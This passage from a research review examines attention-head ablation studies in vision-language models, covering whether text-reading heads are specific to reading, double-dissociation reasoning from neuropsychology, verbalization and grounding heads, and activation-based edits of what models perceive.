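| Formulas | GLM-OCR | 0.978 | 0.132 | 0.962 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.982 | 0.528 | 0.983 |
| | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.948 | 0.286 | 0.925 |

Masking the top heads reduced performance more than masking random heads in all nine comparisons, usually by a wide margin. In GLM-OCR, the formula score dropped by 0.846 with the top heads masked and by 0.016 with random heads masked. The exception was MinerU2.5 on running text, where the error rate was only 7% with the top 20 heads masked, so either other heads compensated or the list missed the most important ones.

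With its top 20 heads switched off, MinerU2.5 wrote "twelve" where the page had "eleven" and left out the option that came next. In a table, it turned "Forbidden" into "Allowed". One of those heads had put half of its image attention on the patches showing "Forbidden", but switching off that head alone left the table unchanged. The wrong words are fluent and of the right type, as one would expect if the language decoder kept generating text without precise information about what was on the page.

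Huangfu and colleagues also ablated heads in two small general-purpose models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, before and after training them on transcription. One result shows how much a single head in the list can matter. For formulas in Qwen3-VL-2B, the top-20 lists from before and after the training shared 19 heads. In the model before transcription training, ablating the heads on the earlier list lowered the formula score from 0.969 to 0.880, while ablating those on the later list lowered it to 0.590.

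Exchanging one head for another therefore more than quadrupled the damage. The trained model showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.801 and 0.584. Nobody has tested whether removing the extra head alone would do this much harm, and it may matter only when the other 19 are removed too. Either way, a head's attention score poorly predicts how much its removal adds to the damage, and a top-20 list can easily omit a head that would change the conclusion.

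### Why some models keep most of their score

These experiments differ most obviously in the share of heads removed. Three groups have ablated heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which allows a rough comparison within one model.

In *VERA*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) rendered long passages as images and asked questions about them. Masking the top five OCR heads, 0.4% of the total, lowered the average F1 score by 0.45 points, while masking five random heads lowered it by 0.66. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention flows from the question to the evidence, and found that the model kept considerable retrieval ability with the top 1% of heads masked. Masking the top 5%, or 58 heads, caused severe failures. In the study by Feucht and colleagues, masking the top 10% left the model unable to transcribe a single word.

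For long documents, Li and colleagues masked every head that was in the top 5% for at least one of four retrieval tasks, which could be between 58 and 232 heads. Scores fell from 71.2 to 8.9 on SlideVQA, a set of questions about presentation slides, and from 48.2 to 5.7 on a set of long documents. Masking random heads lowered the scores to 52.6 and 32.2, so removing this many heads also does a lot of general damage.

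The next table puts the main results on a common scale by dividing the score after ablation by the intact model's score. For running text, the score is one minus the error rate.

| Study | Model and task | Share of heads off | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, questions on rendered text | 0.4% | 97% |
| Baek and colleagues | InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | 2.0% | 62% |
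| Baek and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 2.6% | 78% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | MinerU2.5, text / tables / formulas | 6.0% | 96% / 52% / 54% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | PaddleOCR-VL, text / tables / formulas | 6.9% | 39% / 11% / 30% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | GLM-OCR, text / tables / formulas | 7.8% | 69% / 6% / 13% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Four models, single words | 10% | Close to none |

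Models with a larger share of their heads masked mostly lose more performance, but there are large exceptions. MinerU2.5 still transcribed running text almost perfectly with 6% of its heads masked, whereas InternVL2 lost over a third of its DocVQA score with only 2% masked. When Steinberg and Gal ablated 93 text-selective heads in Qwen3-VL-4B, about 13% of the heads they counted, reading accuracy fell by only 8.2 points.

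The ranking explains some of this. Pei and colleagues also ranked heads by how much of their attention fell on the relevant passage as the model began its answer. Masking the top five of these heads lowered the average score by 4.1 points, about nine times as much as masking the top five OCR heads. On questions about scientific papers, the score fell from 28.4 to 18.8. Finding the right passage may be the harder part of answering a question about a long text, and a ranking based on copying characters would tend to miss the heads that find the passage.

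Ranking heads by attention and by output can also produce quite different lists for the same task. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) compared the two rankings for image retrieval in four VLMs. The top 100 heads by attention and the top 100 by output shared only 35 to 47 heads. The same head ranked first by attention in all four models, but it ranked between 33rd and 55th by output. If the two rankings differ as much for reading heads, Baek and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues may have removed largely different sets of heads, even allowing for the different models.

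The effect of masking also depends on the task. In all three specialised models, running text kept a larger share of its score than tables or formulas did. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but it can rarely guess a number in a table cell or a subscript from context. Faulty markup can also lower the table score. A model with masked heads is most likely to score zero when reading a random word on a photograph, because there is no context to help and no partial credit. It is least likely to do so on questions about documents, where the question gives hints and a partly correct answer still counts.

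The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because a fixed number of heads is a larger share of a smaller model. Qwen2-VL allows a nearly fair comparison, since ten heads are 3% of the 2B version, similar to the share that Baek and colleagues masked with 20 heads in the 7B version. Ablating ten heads in the 2B version raised the error rate on running text modestly, from 0.080 to 0.153, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.099. Ablating 20 raised it to 0.415. On this evidence, Baek and colleagues might well have seen a collapse if they had masked 40 or 50 heads. Formulas followed a different pattern. Ablating only five heads, 1.5% of the model's heads, lowered the formula score from 0.959 to 0.705, while ablating random heads left it at 0.958.

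Specialised training accounts for only part of the difference. Before Qwen2-VL-2B had any extra training on transcription, ablating its top 20 heads lowered its table score by 75% and its formula score by 65%. After the training, the reductions from ablation were 83% and 58%.

The choice of replacement value probably doesn't explain the pattern either. Setting a head's output to zero usually does more incidental harm than replacing it with a mean, but the most complete failure occurred in the study that used a mean.

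The effect of masking seems to depend on when it is applied. Li and colleagues found that masking heads during both input processing and answering was much more damaging than masking them only during the answer. In their long inputs, much of the search for evidence must happen before the answer begins. Huangfu and colleagues intervened only during the answer and still caused severe losses, which suggests that a model transcribing a document retrieves the text piece by piece as it writes.

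### Necessity and the number of heads

The ablations are strong evidence that sets of high-ranking heads matter far more for reading than random sets do, provided the sets are large enough. The result holds for zero and mean ablation, for general and specialised models, and, in the work by Huangfu and colleagues, on new pages with controls matched by layer. In their retrieval tests, Li and colleagues blocked only the paths from the evidence to the question and answer, leaving the rest of each head's computation intact. Performance still fell substantially, so the damage from ablation comes at least partly from cutting off the evidence.

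Fewer cases support the stricter claim that the heads are necessary, meaning that reading fails without them. Reading fails for single words with 10% of heads masked and for tables in GLM-OCR with 8% masked, but not for DocVQA with 2 to 3% masked or for running text in MinerU2.5 with 6% masked. These results apply to each set of heads as a whole, and none of the experiments shows that reading depends on any one head.

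Impairing reading takes only a few heads, about 2 to 3% of a model's total, but abolishing it takes the top 10%, which is more than "a few". In Qwen3-VL-2B, the top 10% is 45 heads, nearly as many as there are in three of its 28 layers. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, it is 336 heads, as many as there are in six of its 60 layers.

Feucht and colleagues conclude that 10% of the heads are responsible for reading, but their curves measure how many heads must be ablated, in the order of a particular ranking, before the score reaches its minimum. Many of the ablated heads may have contributed nothing, especially as the ranking depends much more on the direction of a head's output than on its strength. A better ranking might abolish reading with far fewer ablations. Conversely, heads outside the top 10% may contribute to reading without being able to sustain it alone, and an ablation that stops once the score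 has collapsed would not reveal them.

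## Whether the text-reading heads are specific to reading

Disabling enough high-ranking heads stops a VLM from reading, but that does not show that reading is all the heads do. They could handle only text in images, copy words from any source, including the prompt, or describe any part of an image, with or without text. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury takes away one ability, and their standard evidence for separate functions is a double dissociation.

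### The double dissociation

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates the question of whether other regions are also involved in this ability (localisation) from the question of whether the temporal lobes do anything else (dedication). Whether the reading heads are specific to reading is a question of dedication, but the masking experiments on them mainly bear on localisation.

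If damage to a brain region impairs sight, an obvious way to test whether the region is dedicated to sight is to check that another ability survives, such as telling things apart by touch. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined the double dissociation in 1955, thought this test too weak, because both abilities might depend on the region, with sight the more fragile of the two. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which can make running impossible and leave walking normal, even though walking also uses the knee. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else and the opposite pattern of abilities.

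Two memory patients show how this works. After surgery on the temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. KF, who had a left parietal injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. The leading theory at the time held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, which fits HM's case but doesn't explain how KF could learn normally with such poor short-term memory.

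Even opposite patterns can come from a single system. In this invented example, two patients have different amounts of damage to the same system.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Severe damage | 5 | 20 |

The patient with mild damage does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the patient with severe damage does better on task 2 than on task 1. This pattern can arise simply because performance on task 1 holds up for a while and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Davies describes a remedy from the psychologist Tim Shallice, comparing the patients with each other on each task. In a crossover, patient A does better than patient B on one task and worse on the other. A single system in which more damage never improves performance cannot produce a crossover. The table has no crossover, because the patient with mild damage does better on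 both tasks.

### Double dissociations without separate parts

Inferring how a healthy mind works from an injured one requires an assumption about the undamaged parts. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls the assumption that they continue to work as before the locality assumption. She argues that it is probably false in general, because the brain processes information in a graded, distributed and interactive way. She re-examined selective deficits in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention and in consciously recognising faces. In all three cases, dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind. A reply in the same journal, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), argued that researchers could give up locality without accepting distributed representations, and that many had already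 done so.

Ablating heads in a VLM only partly satisfies the locality assumption. The remaining heads keep their weights, but the later ones receive a changed residual stream and so produce different outputs. Some of the harm from masking OCR heads may therefore come from changes in later heads that the researchers did not mask.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a double dissociation in a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. As Davies explains, one set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning and a feedback loop then refined it. Removing 20% of the connections that produced the rough version severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words and largely spared its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the feedback loop impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet the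 network used all its connections for both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on the feedback loop for them.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with 80 words. At each level of damage, they removed random connections from 100 trained copies. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level some copies had more trouble with concrete words. They count this as a double dissociation, since by the traditional standard one patient of each kind is enough. That standard is easy to meet, because random variation between copies could produce a few copies of each kind.

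In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested lesion methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early video game console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed.

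Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game. They argue that the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Likewise, a head that matters for questions about documents but not for questions about plain text could perform a basic operation that only the document test requires. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic.

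### What a double dissociation is worth

Davies accepts that networks without separate parts can produce double dissociations, but argues that this does not discredit the method. Neuropsychologists, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of their evidence and do not need a proof. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid C)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(C)}$$

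A double dissociation favours the theory that the two tasks use separate mechanisms if it would be more likely under that theory than if they shared one, even if a shared mechanism could also produce it.

One of the critics' own experiments shows how unlikely a double dissociation can be under *C*. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies could still handle regular verbs but not irregular ones, and only one showed the reverse. Davies calculates from this that two random lesions would produce a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. Comparing the theories would also require the same figure for a network with two separate routes.

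The cognitive scientist Nick Chater is more sceptical. He argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, though even a single dissociation can challenge particular models. He thinks researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

The same dissociation is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms in a VLM, because researchers do not choose the heads at random. Suppose every head in a shared mechanism handles both images and plain text, but some contribute slightly more to one than to the other. Ranking the heads separately for each task would select those that contribute most to it, and ablating them could produce a double dissociation even though both tasks use the same mechanism. Such a result would still show that the heads are not interchangeable.

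### The case for separate reading heads

Baek and colleagues argue that OCR heads are a distinct group from retrieval heads, which copy from plain text. Their masking results partly support this. In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking 20 OCR heads harmed document reading more than masking 20 retrieval heads did, and the reverse was true on plain text. But masking retrieval heads also harmed document reading more than masking random heads did. InternVL2-8B showed the same pattern only when the plain-text test was HotpotQA, where the results were noisy.

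They also measured both functions in a single run by having Qwen2-VL-7B write out its reasoning before answering questions about text in images. Each head received an OCR score for reading words from the image into the reasoning, and a retrieval score for copying the answer from the reasoning. The ten best OCR heads averaged 0.40 for reading and 0.01 for copying. The ten best retrieval heads averaged 0.47 for copying and 0.29 for reading.

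The researchers chose each group of heads for its high score on its own task, so its score on the other task is more informative. Those scores suggest that the best OCR heads specialise in images, whereas the best retrieval heads work on both images and text. This one-way dissociation concerns where the heads attend, not which tasks depend on them.

Their third piece of evidence is the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one:

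$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity between two groups of heads is 0 if they have no heads in common and 1 if they are identical. For heads with an average score above 0.1, it was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. Baek and colleagues take these low values as confirmation that the two kinds of head are distinct.

They also compared the groups within narrower ranges of scores, and the similarity in Qwen2-VL-7B fell to 0.076 for heads scoring between 0.5 and 1. The ranges themselves partly cause these lower figures. A head that scores 0.55 on text and 0.45 on images does both about equally well but counts as a mismatch because its scores are in different ranges.

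### The case for a shared copying mechanism

Huangfu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a model reads an image by repeatedly finding the next piece of text and copying it, using heads that also do this for plain text. They ranked the heads of Qwen2-VL-2B once for transcribing images and once for retrieving a needle from a text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, whereas two random lists of 20 would share about one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps were 15, 15 and 13.

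The rankings of all heads were also similar, with rank correlations from 0.677 to 0.886 across both models. This is weaker evidence than the top-20 overlap, because many heads may score close to zero on any such test if most of their attention goes to an attention sink, and those heads would make almost any two rankings correlate. A third ranking, based on attention to objects in photographs, would show how much of the correlation is specific to copying.

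Huangfu and colleagues then ablated the heads for one task and tested the model on the other. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's words that the model recalled.

| Heads ablated | Test | Qwen2-VL-2B, 20 heads | Qwen3-VL-2B, 27 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Running text in images (error) | 0.111 → 0.623 | 0.012 → 0.166 |
| Retrieval | Tables in images | 0.672 → 0.160 | 0.622 → 0.126 |
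| Retrieval | Formulas in images | 0.961 → 0.350 | 0.970 → 0.528 |
| OCR, running text | Retrieval from plain text | 0.906 → 0.356 | 1.000 → 0.967 |
| OCR, tables | Retrieval from plain text | 0.906 → 0.400 | 1.000 → 0.406 |
| OCR, formulas | Retrieval from plain text | 0.906 → 0.250 | 1.000 → 0.339 |

In Qwen2-VL-2B, the damage is severe in both directions. Ablating the retrieval heads raised the error rate on running text by 0.51, compared with 0.34 for ablating the model's own OCR heads on a slightly different set of pages. The OCR heads are therefore hard to call specific to reading in this model. Some of the damage to tables is general, because ablating random heads lowered the score on a similar test from 0.613 to 0.392. Huangfu and colleagues do not report a random control for the retrieval test.

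The results for Qwen3-VL-2B are less clear. Ablating the top 20 OCR heads left retrieval perfect, although removing the same number had badly damaged the transcription of running text. Qwen3-VL-2B has more heads than Qwen2-VL-2B, so Huangfu and colleagues increased the number to 27 to ablate the same share of heads in both models, about 6%. Retrieval then collapsed if the heads came from the table or formula ranking but hardly changed if they came from the ranking for running text.

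One possible explanation is that the retrieval test was too easy. Davies recounts experiments by the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley in which destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, though rats could still run a simple maze after losing half. A model that retrieves every word when intact may similarly have spare capacity. But an easy test cannot explain why disabling 27 heads from the table ranking did so much more damage than disabling 27 from the ranking for running text. In this model, some of the heads that matter most for running text may contribute little to retrieval.

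The number of shared heads also predicts the damage poorly. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the top-20 lists for running text and for tables each shared 15 heads with the retrieval list, but the 27-head versions of those lists had very different effects on retrieval.

### How the overlap results can agree

Part of the apparent conflict between the two groups' overlap figures comes from the measure, Jaccard similarity. When two sets of heads differ in size, their similarity can be low even if one set is entirely inside the other. For example, if a model has 30 retrieval heads and 60 OCR heads, and all 30 retrieval heads are also OCR heads, the Jaccard similarity is only 30/60, or 0.5.

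Huangfu and colleagues instead report the share of OCR heads that are also retrieval heads. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 31 heads met their threshold for retrieval. Their percentages imply the following counts, which let us calculate the Jaccard similarity.

| Content | OCR heads | Also retrieval heads | Share of OCR heads | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 13 | 12 | 92% | 0.38 |
| Tables | 16 | 15 | 94% | 0.47 |
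| Formulas | 7 | 6 | 86% | 0.19 |

These similarities are not far from the 0.347 and 0.133 that Baek and colleagues interpret as evidence of separate groups, so the same counts can be reported as either 92% overlap or low similarity.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the larger group is *r* times the size of the smaller, and a share *c* of the smaller group is also in the larger, then

$$J = \frac{c}{1 + r - c}, \qquad c = \frac{J(1+r)}{1+J}$$

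Baek and colleagues found an average of 91.3% more OCR heads than retrieval heads, so *r* is about 1.91. If that average held in both models, about 75% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B would also be OCR heads, compared with about 34% in InternVL2-8B. The overlap in Qwen2-VL-7B would be substantial, but InternVL2-8B would still be fairly good evidence that the groups are separate.

Baek and colleagues found more OCR heads than retrieval heads, whereas Huangfu and colleagues found fewer. This is probably partly because Baek and colleagues used a more lenient scoring rule for images.

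The best OCR heads scored only 0.01 for copying in one study, while most of them were retrieval heads in the other. This difference is harder to explain. Copying an answer from a few lines of the model's own reasoning may use different heads from finding a short passage planted in a long text. The models also differed in size, which may have affected the results. Applying both scoring methods to a single model would help separate these explanations.

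### The object test and its blind spot

If the shared heads were important for vision in general, ablating them should also impair object recognition. Huangfu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B by ablating only the heads that met the thresholds for both reading and retrieval. They measured accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Ablating the 12 running-text heads lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for random heads. Ablating the 15 table heads and the 6 formula heads each lowered it by 0.22 points, compared with 0.21 and 0.11 for random heads. None of the differences was statistically significant.

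The test of the heads for running text is weak because it removed only 12 of them. Ablating the top ten had only a modest effect even on reading in this model, so removing 12 might not do much harm to any task. The formula heads provide a better test, since ablating just the top five substantially damaged formula transcription.

A bigger problem is that POPE has only yes-or-no answers. Feucht and colleagues ablated the top OCR heads of Qwen3-VL-2B and tested it on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. Accuracy did not fall on questions with a yes-or-no answer or a number. On other questions, such as what type of food an image shows, it fell slightly more than when they ablated random heads. POPE would not reveal this kind of damage. Its results make it unlikely that the model needs the shared heads to detect objects, but the model could still need them to name what it sees.

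### Heads that put image content into words

Feucht and colleagues argue that their OCR heads have this broader role, and call them verbalization heads. In one demonstration, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B a photograph of a bird with the word "bike" on it and asked for a transcription. The model output "bike". When they forced the top 10% of the heads to attend to the bird's wing instead, it output "feathers", and when they forced the heads to attend to a branch, it output "branch".

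The heads also shift their attention in normal use. In an image with a mouse and the subtitle "[steamboat sound]", the two highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle when the model was asked for a transcription, to the mouse when it was asked which animal was in the image, and to a lifesaver when it was asked what colour the lifesaver was.

To study what the heads extract without redirecting their attention each time, Feucht and colleagues combined their weights into one matrix:

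$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 10\%} W_O^h W_V^h$$

Each head's value and output matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, determine its output when it attends to a position. Multiplying *L* by the vector *a* at an image token therefore gives roughly the combined output the heads would have if they attended only to that token. Applying the logit lens to *La* gives word probabilities.

This verbalization lens produces sensible words from the first layer of the decoder, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud, where the ordinary logit lens produces mostly noise. It was nearly perfect at detecting whether a photograph contained a given object, but less good at locating the object. In Qwen3-VL-2B, its average intersection over union with the object's true outline was 0.249, compared with 0.223 for the ordinary logit lens and 0.157 for a lens built from random heads.

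They also reversed the matrix to edit what the model perceives. To replace an ant with an iPod, they take the vocabulary vector $u_c$ for each word and compute a matching direction in the residual stream, $v_c = L^{+} u_c$. Here $L^{+}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest dimensions of *L*. They then change the vector *a* at every image token in every layer:

$$a^* = a - \lambda v_{\text{ant}} + \alpha \lambda v_{\text{iPod}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a \cdot v_{\text{ant}}}{\lVert v_{\text{ant}} \rVert^2}$$

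The number λ measures how much of the "ant" direction the token contains, so tokens elsewhere in the image hardly change. The factor α sets the strength of the new concept. After this edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green plant stem. When the edit replaced a tractor with a revolver, Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a car, apparently to account for the wheels, number plate and driver.

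Feucht and colleagues tested the edits on 256 photographs with randomly chosen replacements and had another language model grade the captions. The edits worked better than adding and subtracting the vocabulary vectors directly. They generally needed an α above 1, but in an earlier trial an α of 10 damaged the rest of the description.

This is good evidence that the heads' weights can translate much more than text, and that the directions they read from affect captions. It is weaker evidence about what the heads normally do, because redirecting a head's attention shows what it would write in a situation the experimenters created. The edits change the image tokens, so any other head or MLP that reads those tokens could have caused the new caption. The VQAv2 ablation tests the heads' normal role more directly, and its effect was small.

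The choice of heads may also make reading heads look more general than they are, because the ranking favours heads that write finished words. Heads earlier in the decoder that pick out letter shapes could be more specific to text.

Overlap with other known heads suggests that the verbalization heads have several roles. Language models use "filter heads" to pick out items that match a request. Of the 11 filter heads in the language model from which Qwen3-VL-2B was built, six are in the same positions as verbalization heads, when about one would be expected by chance. This fits the view of Huangfu and colleagues that reading reuses heads that a language model already has. "Gaze heads" track the part of an image that a model is describing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 29 of 100 gaze heads are also verbalization heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

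### What training on transcription changes

If reading relied on its own heads, training a model to read better might create new ones. Huangfu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B on 12,000 transcription examples, using a method that adds a small correction to the weights, and then ranked the heads again.

| Content | Qwen2-VL-2B, top 20 kept | Qwen3-VL-2B, top 20 kept |
|---|---|---|
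| Running text | 18 | 17 |
| Tables | 18 | 20 |
| Formulas | 18 | 19 |

The order of all heads also changed little, with rank correlations from 0.874 to 0.942. Yet Qwen2-VL-2B's error rate on running text fell from 0.080 to 0.013, so better reading evidently did not require a new set of top heads.

The training did shift the balance between existing heads. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 heads' share of the total OCR score rose by about two to three percentage points for each kind of content. Two heads became stronger for all three kinds and one became weaker for all three. The number of heads on all three top-20 lists rose from 12 to 14, so the heads became slightly less specialised by kind of content.

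These results are weak evidence of how the heads first acquired their role. Both models could already read, and the training run may have been too short to reorganise them. The prompts changed along with the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. A better test would follow the same heads from the original language model through its first training on images. If the heads that copy text before that training become the heads that read afterwards, the case for reuse would be much stronger.

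### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

The existing cross-task ablations remove whole lists of heads, and those lists have many heads in common. Ablating the retrieval list in Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, also removes 13 of the top 20 heads for running text. A better experiment would group heads by whether they rank high only for reading, only for copying plain text, or for both. It would then ablate equal numbers from each group, with random controls matched by layer.

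The tests should differ only in where the answer comes from, following Jonas and Kording's advice to isolate a single operation. A model could copy a random letter string from an image in one test and the same string from the prompt in another. A third test could ask it to name an object in a photograph, with an open answer to avoid the blind spot of POPE's yes-or-no questions. The intact model should score about equally on all three, and below 100%, so that none is much easier to disrupt than the others.

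| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Separate reading heads | Ablating reading-only heads harms reading from images and spares copying from the prompt. Ablating copying-only heads does the reverse. |
| Shared copying mechanism | Ablating the shared heads harms reading and copying and spares object naming. The reading-only heads matter little. |
| General verbalization | Ablating reading heads harms object naming about as much as reading. |

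Repeating each ablation with different numbers of heads would show whether any crossover holds across levels of damage. Qwen3-VL-2B is the natural model to start with, because Huangfu and colleagues have ranked its heads by attention and Feucht and colleagues have ranked them by output. Using both rankings would show whether heads that attend to the text are more specific to reading than heads that output the word.

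## Head ablation for visual abilities other than reading

Reading depends heavily on a few per cent of a VLM's heads, but other visual abilities may depend on equally few heads, or even on the same ones. Researchers have tested this for finding objects, classifying images and writing captions. Some switched heads off, while others reversed the heads' output or redirected their attention.

### Finding the object that a phrase describes

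In visual grounding, a model receives an image and a phrase such as "the man in the red hat" and writes the coordinates of a box around that object. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, ranked heads by the attention from the model's answer tokens to the image tokens that overlap the correct box. This score resembles the summed attention that Li and colleagues used, but it measures attention from the answer instead of the question. Park and colleagues averaged the score over 200 images and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

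They then set the heads' output to zero and tested the models on 8,611 other RefCOCO examples. An answer counted as correct if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. Twenty heads are 2.6% of the total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and 1.7% in the other two models.

| Model | Intact | Top 5 off | Top 10 off | Top 20 off | Top 50 off | Random 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
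| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.6 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.5 | 64.5 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 88.9 |

Grounding collapses faster than reading did. The models that Baek and colleagues tested kept 62 to 78% of their score on document questions with a similar share of heads masked. The tests exaggerate the contrast, though, because a model can sometimes guess a word from the question but can hardly guess coordinates, and a box that is slightly too far off earns no credit.

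The masked model usually still wrote a well-formed box but put it in the wrong place, so the damage was not a general breakdown. Masking the visual retrieval heads also harmed grounding more than masking the same number of OCR heads or text retrieval heads, which is a stricter comparison than masking random heads.

As with reading, a single head may make a large difference. On a second dataset, Toloka, ablating five heads lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 67.4% to 7.0%. Four of these heads are also in the top five for RefCOCO. The remaining head ranks ninth for RefCOCO, so it is among the ten whose removal lowered RefCOCO accuracy from 79.3% to 9.6%. That head could be critical, or the two datasets could differ in difficulty. Ablating it alone, and then the other nine without it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

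How concentrated the ability looks also depends on how the heads are ranked. When Park and colleagues ranked them by attention from the question's tokens instead of the answer's, removing the top ten heads of Qwen3-VL-8B left accuracy at 80.5%, compared with 33.4% for the original ranking. With 50 heads removed, accuracy was 7.2% and 9.3% for the two rankings.

### One set of heads, many tasks

The heads found with boxes turned out to matter for much else. Park and colleagues masked the same 20 heads and tested the four models on seven sets of questions about images. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

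| Test | Intact | Visual retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of objects (VAW) | 74.8 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Single objects (Spatial457) | 78.2 | 36.9 | 76.4 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 88.4 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 66.5 | 43.0 | 69.4 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and test, masking the chosen heads lowered scores by 9.4 to 41.3 points, whereas masking random heads never lowered them by more than 4.6. Several of the tests are multiple choice, so guessing probably hides part of the loss.

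Park and colleagues describe the heads as functionally specific, meaning that masking them damages the content of an answer but leaves its form intact. The heads are not specific to grounding in the sense used for reading heads, where removing them should harm little else. They seem to find the relevant place in the image and bring information from it to the answer, a step that many visual tasks need.

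This step may come more from the language model than from the image training. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B are built on the same language model but have different image encoders and training. Masking each model's 20 heads at the same positions in the other model lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. The result fits Huangfu and colleagues' argument that VLMs reuse heads their language models already had, although it does not show what these heads did before they received images.

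In an earlier paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*, Kang and colleagues (2025) selected heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate that attention in a compact area. Gandikota and Bau (2026) explain in *Gaze Heads* that the attention maps of three such heads are enough to draw a box around the object without extra training. This does not show that the model relies on those heads to write its own answer, and masking heads chosen this way harmed grounding less than masking the visual retrieval heads did.

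### Identifying an object and locating it

Detecting a dog in a photograph and locating it could rely on the same heads or different ones. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared the two abilities in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B. They ranked heads by activation patching, which measures a head's effect on the answer and not just its attention.

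They took 50 photographs and made a copy of each with the object painted out. They then ran the model on the copy while giving one head its activations from the original. The mediation fraction measures how much of the lost information that head restores:

$$MF = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

Each *P* is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, for the copy (base), the patched run and the original (source). If perplexity is 20 without the object, 4 with it and 12 after patching, patching the head has removed half of the difference. Most heads scored close to zero for both abilities.

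The top-ten lists for the two abilities shared two heads in each LLaVA model and one in InternVL. The top-50 lists shared 20 and 15 heads in the LLaVA models and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two abilities depend on largely distinct heads. But InternVL3.5-8B has 1,152 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share only about two. Its overlap of 18 is well below half of each list but still about eight times what chance would produce.

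Zeroing the heads that ranked high for identifying objects also severely reduced accuracy at locating them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies an object and then works out its extent. This is plausible and fits their finding that both abilities need information from early layers, after which localisation needs some further processing. However, the identification list includes many of the localisation heads, so zeroing everything on it would harm localisation even if the two abilities ran in parallel. Zeroing only the heads unique to the identification list would distinguish between these explanations.

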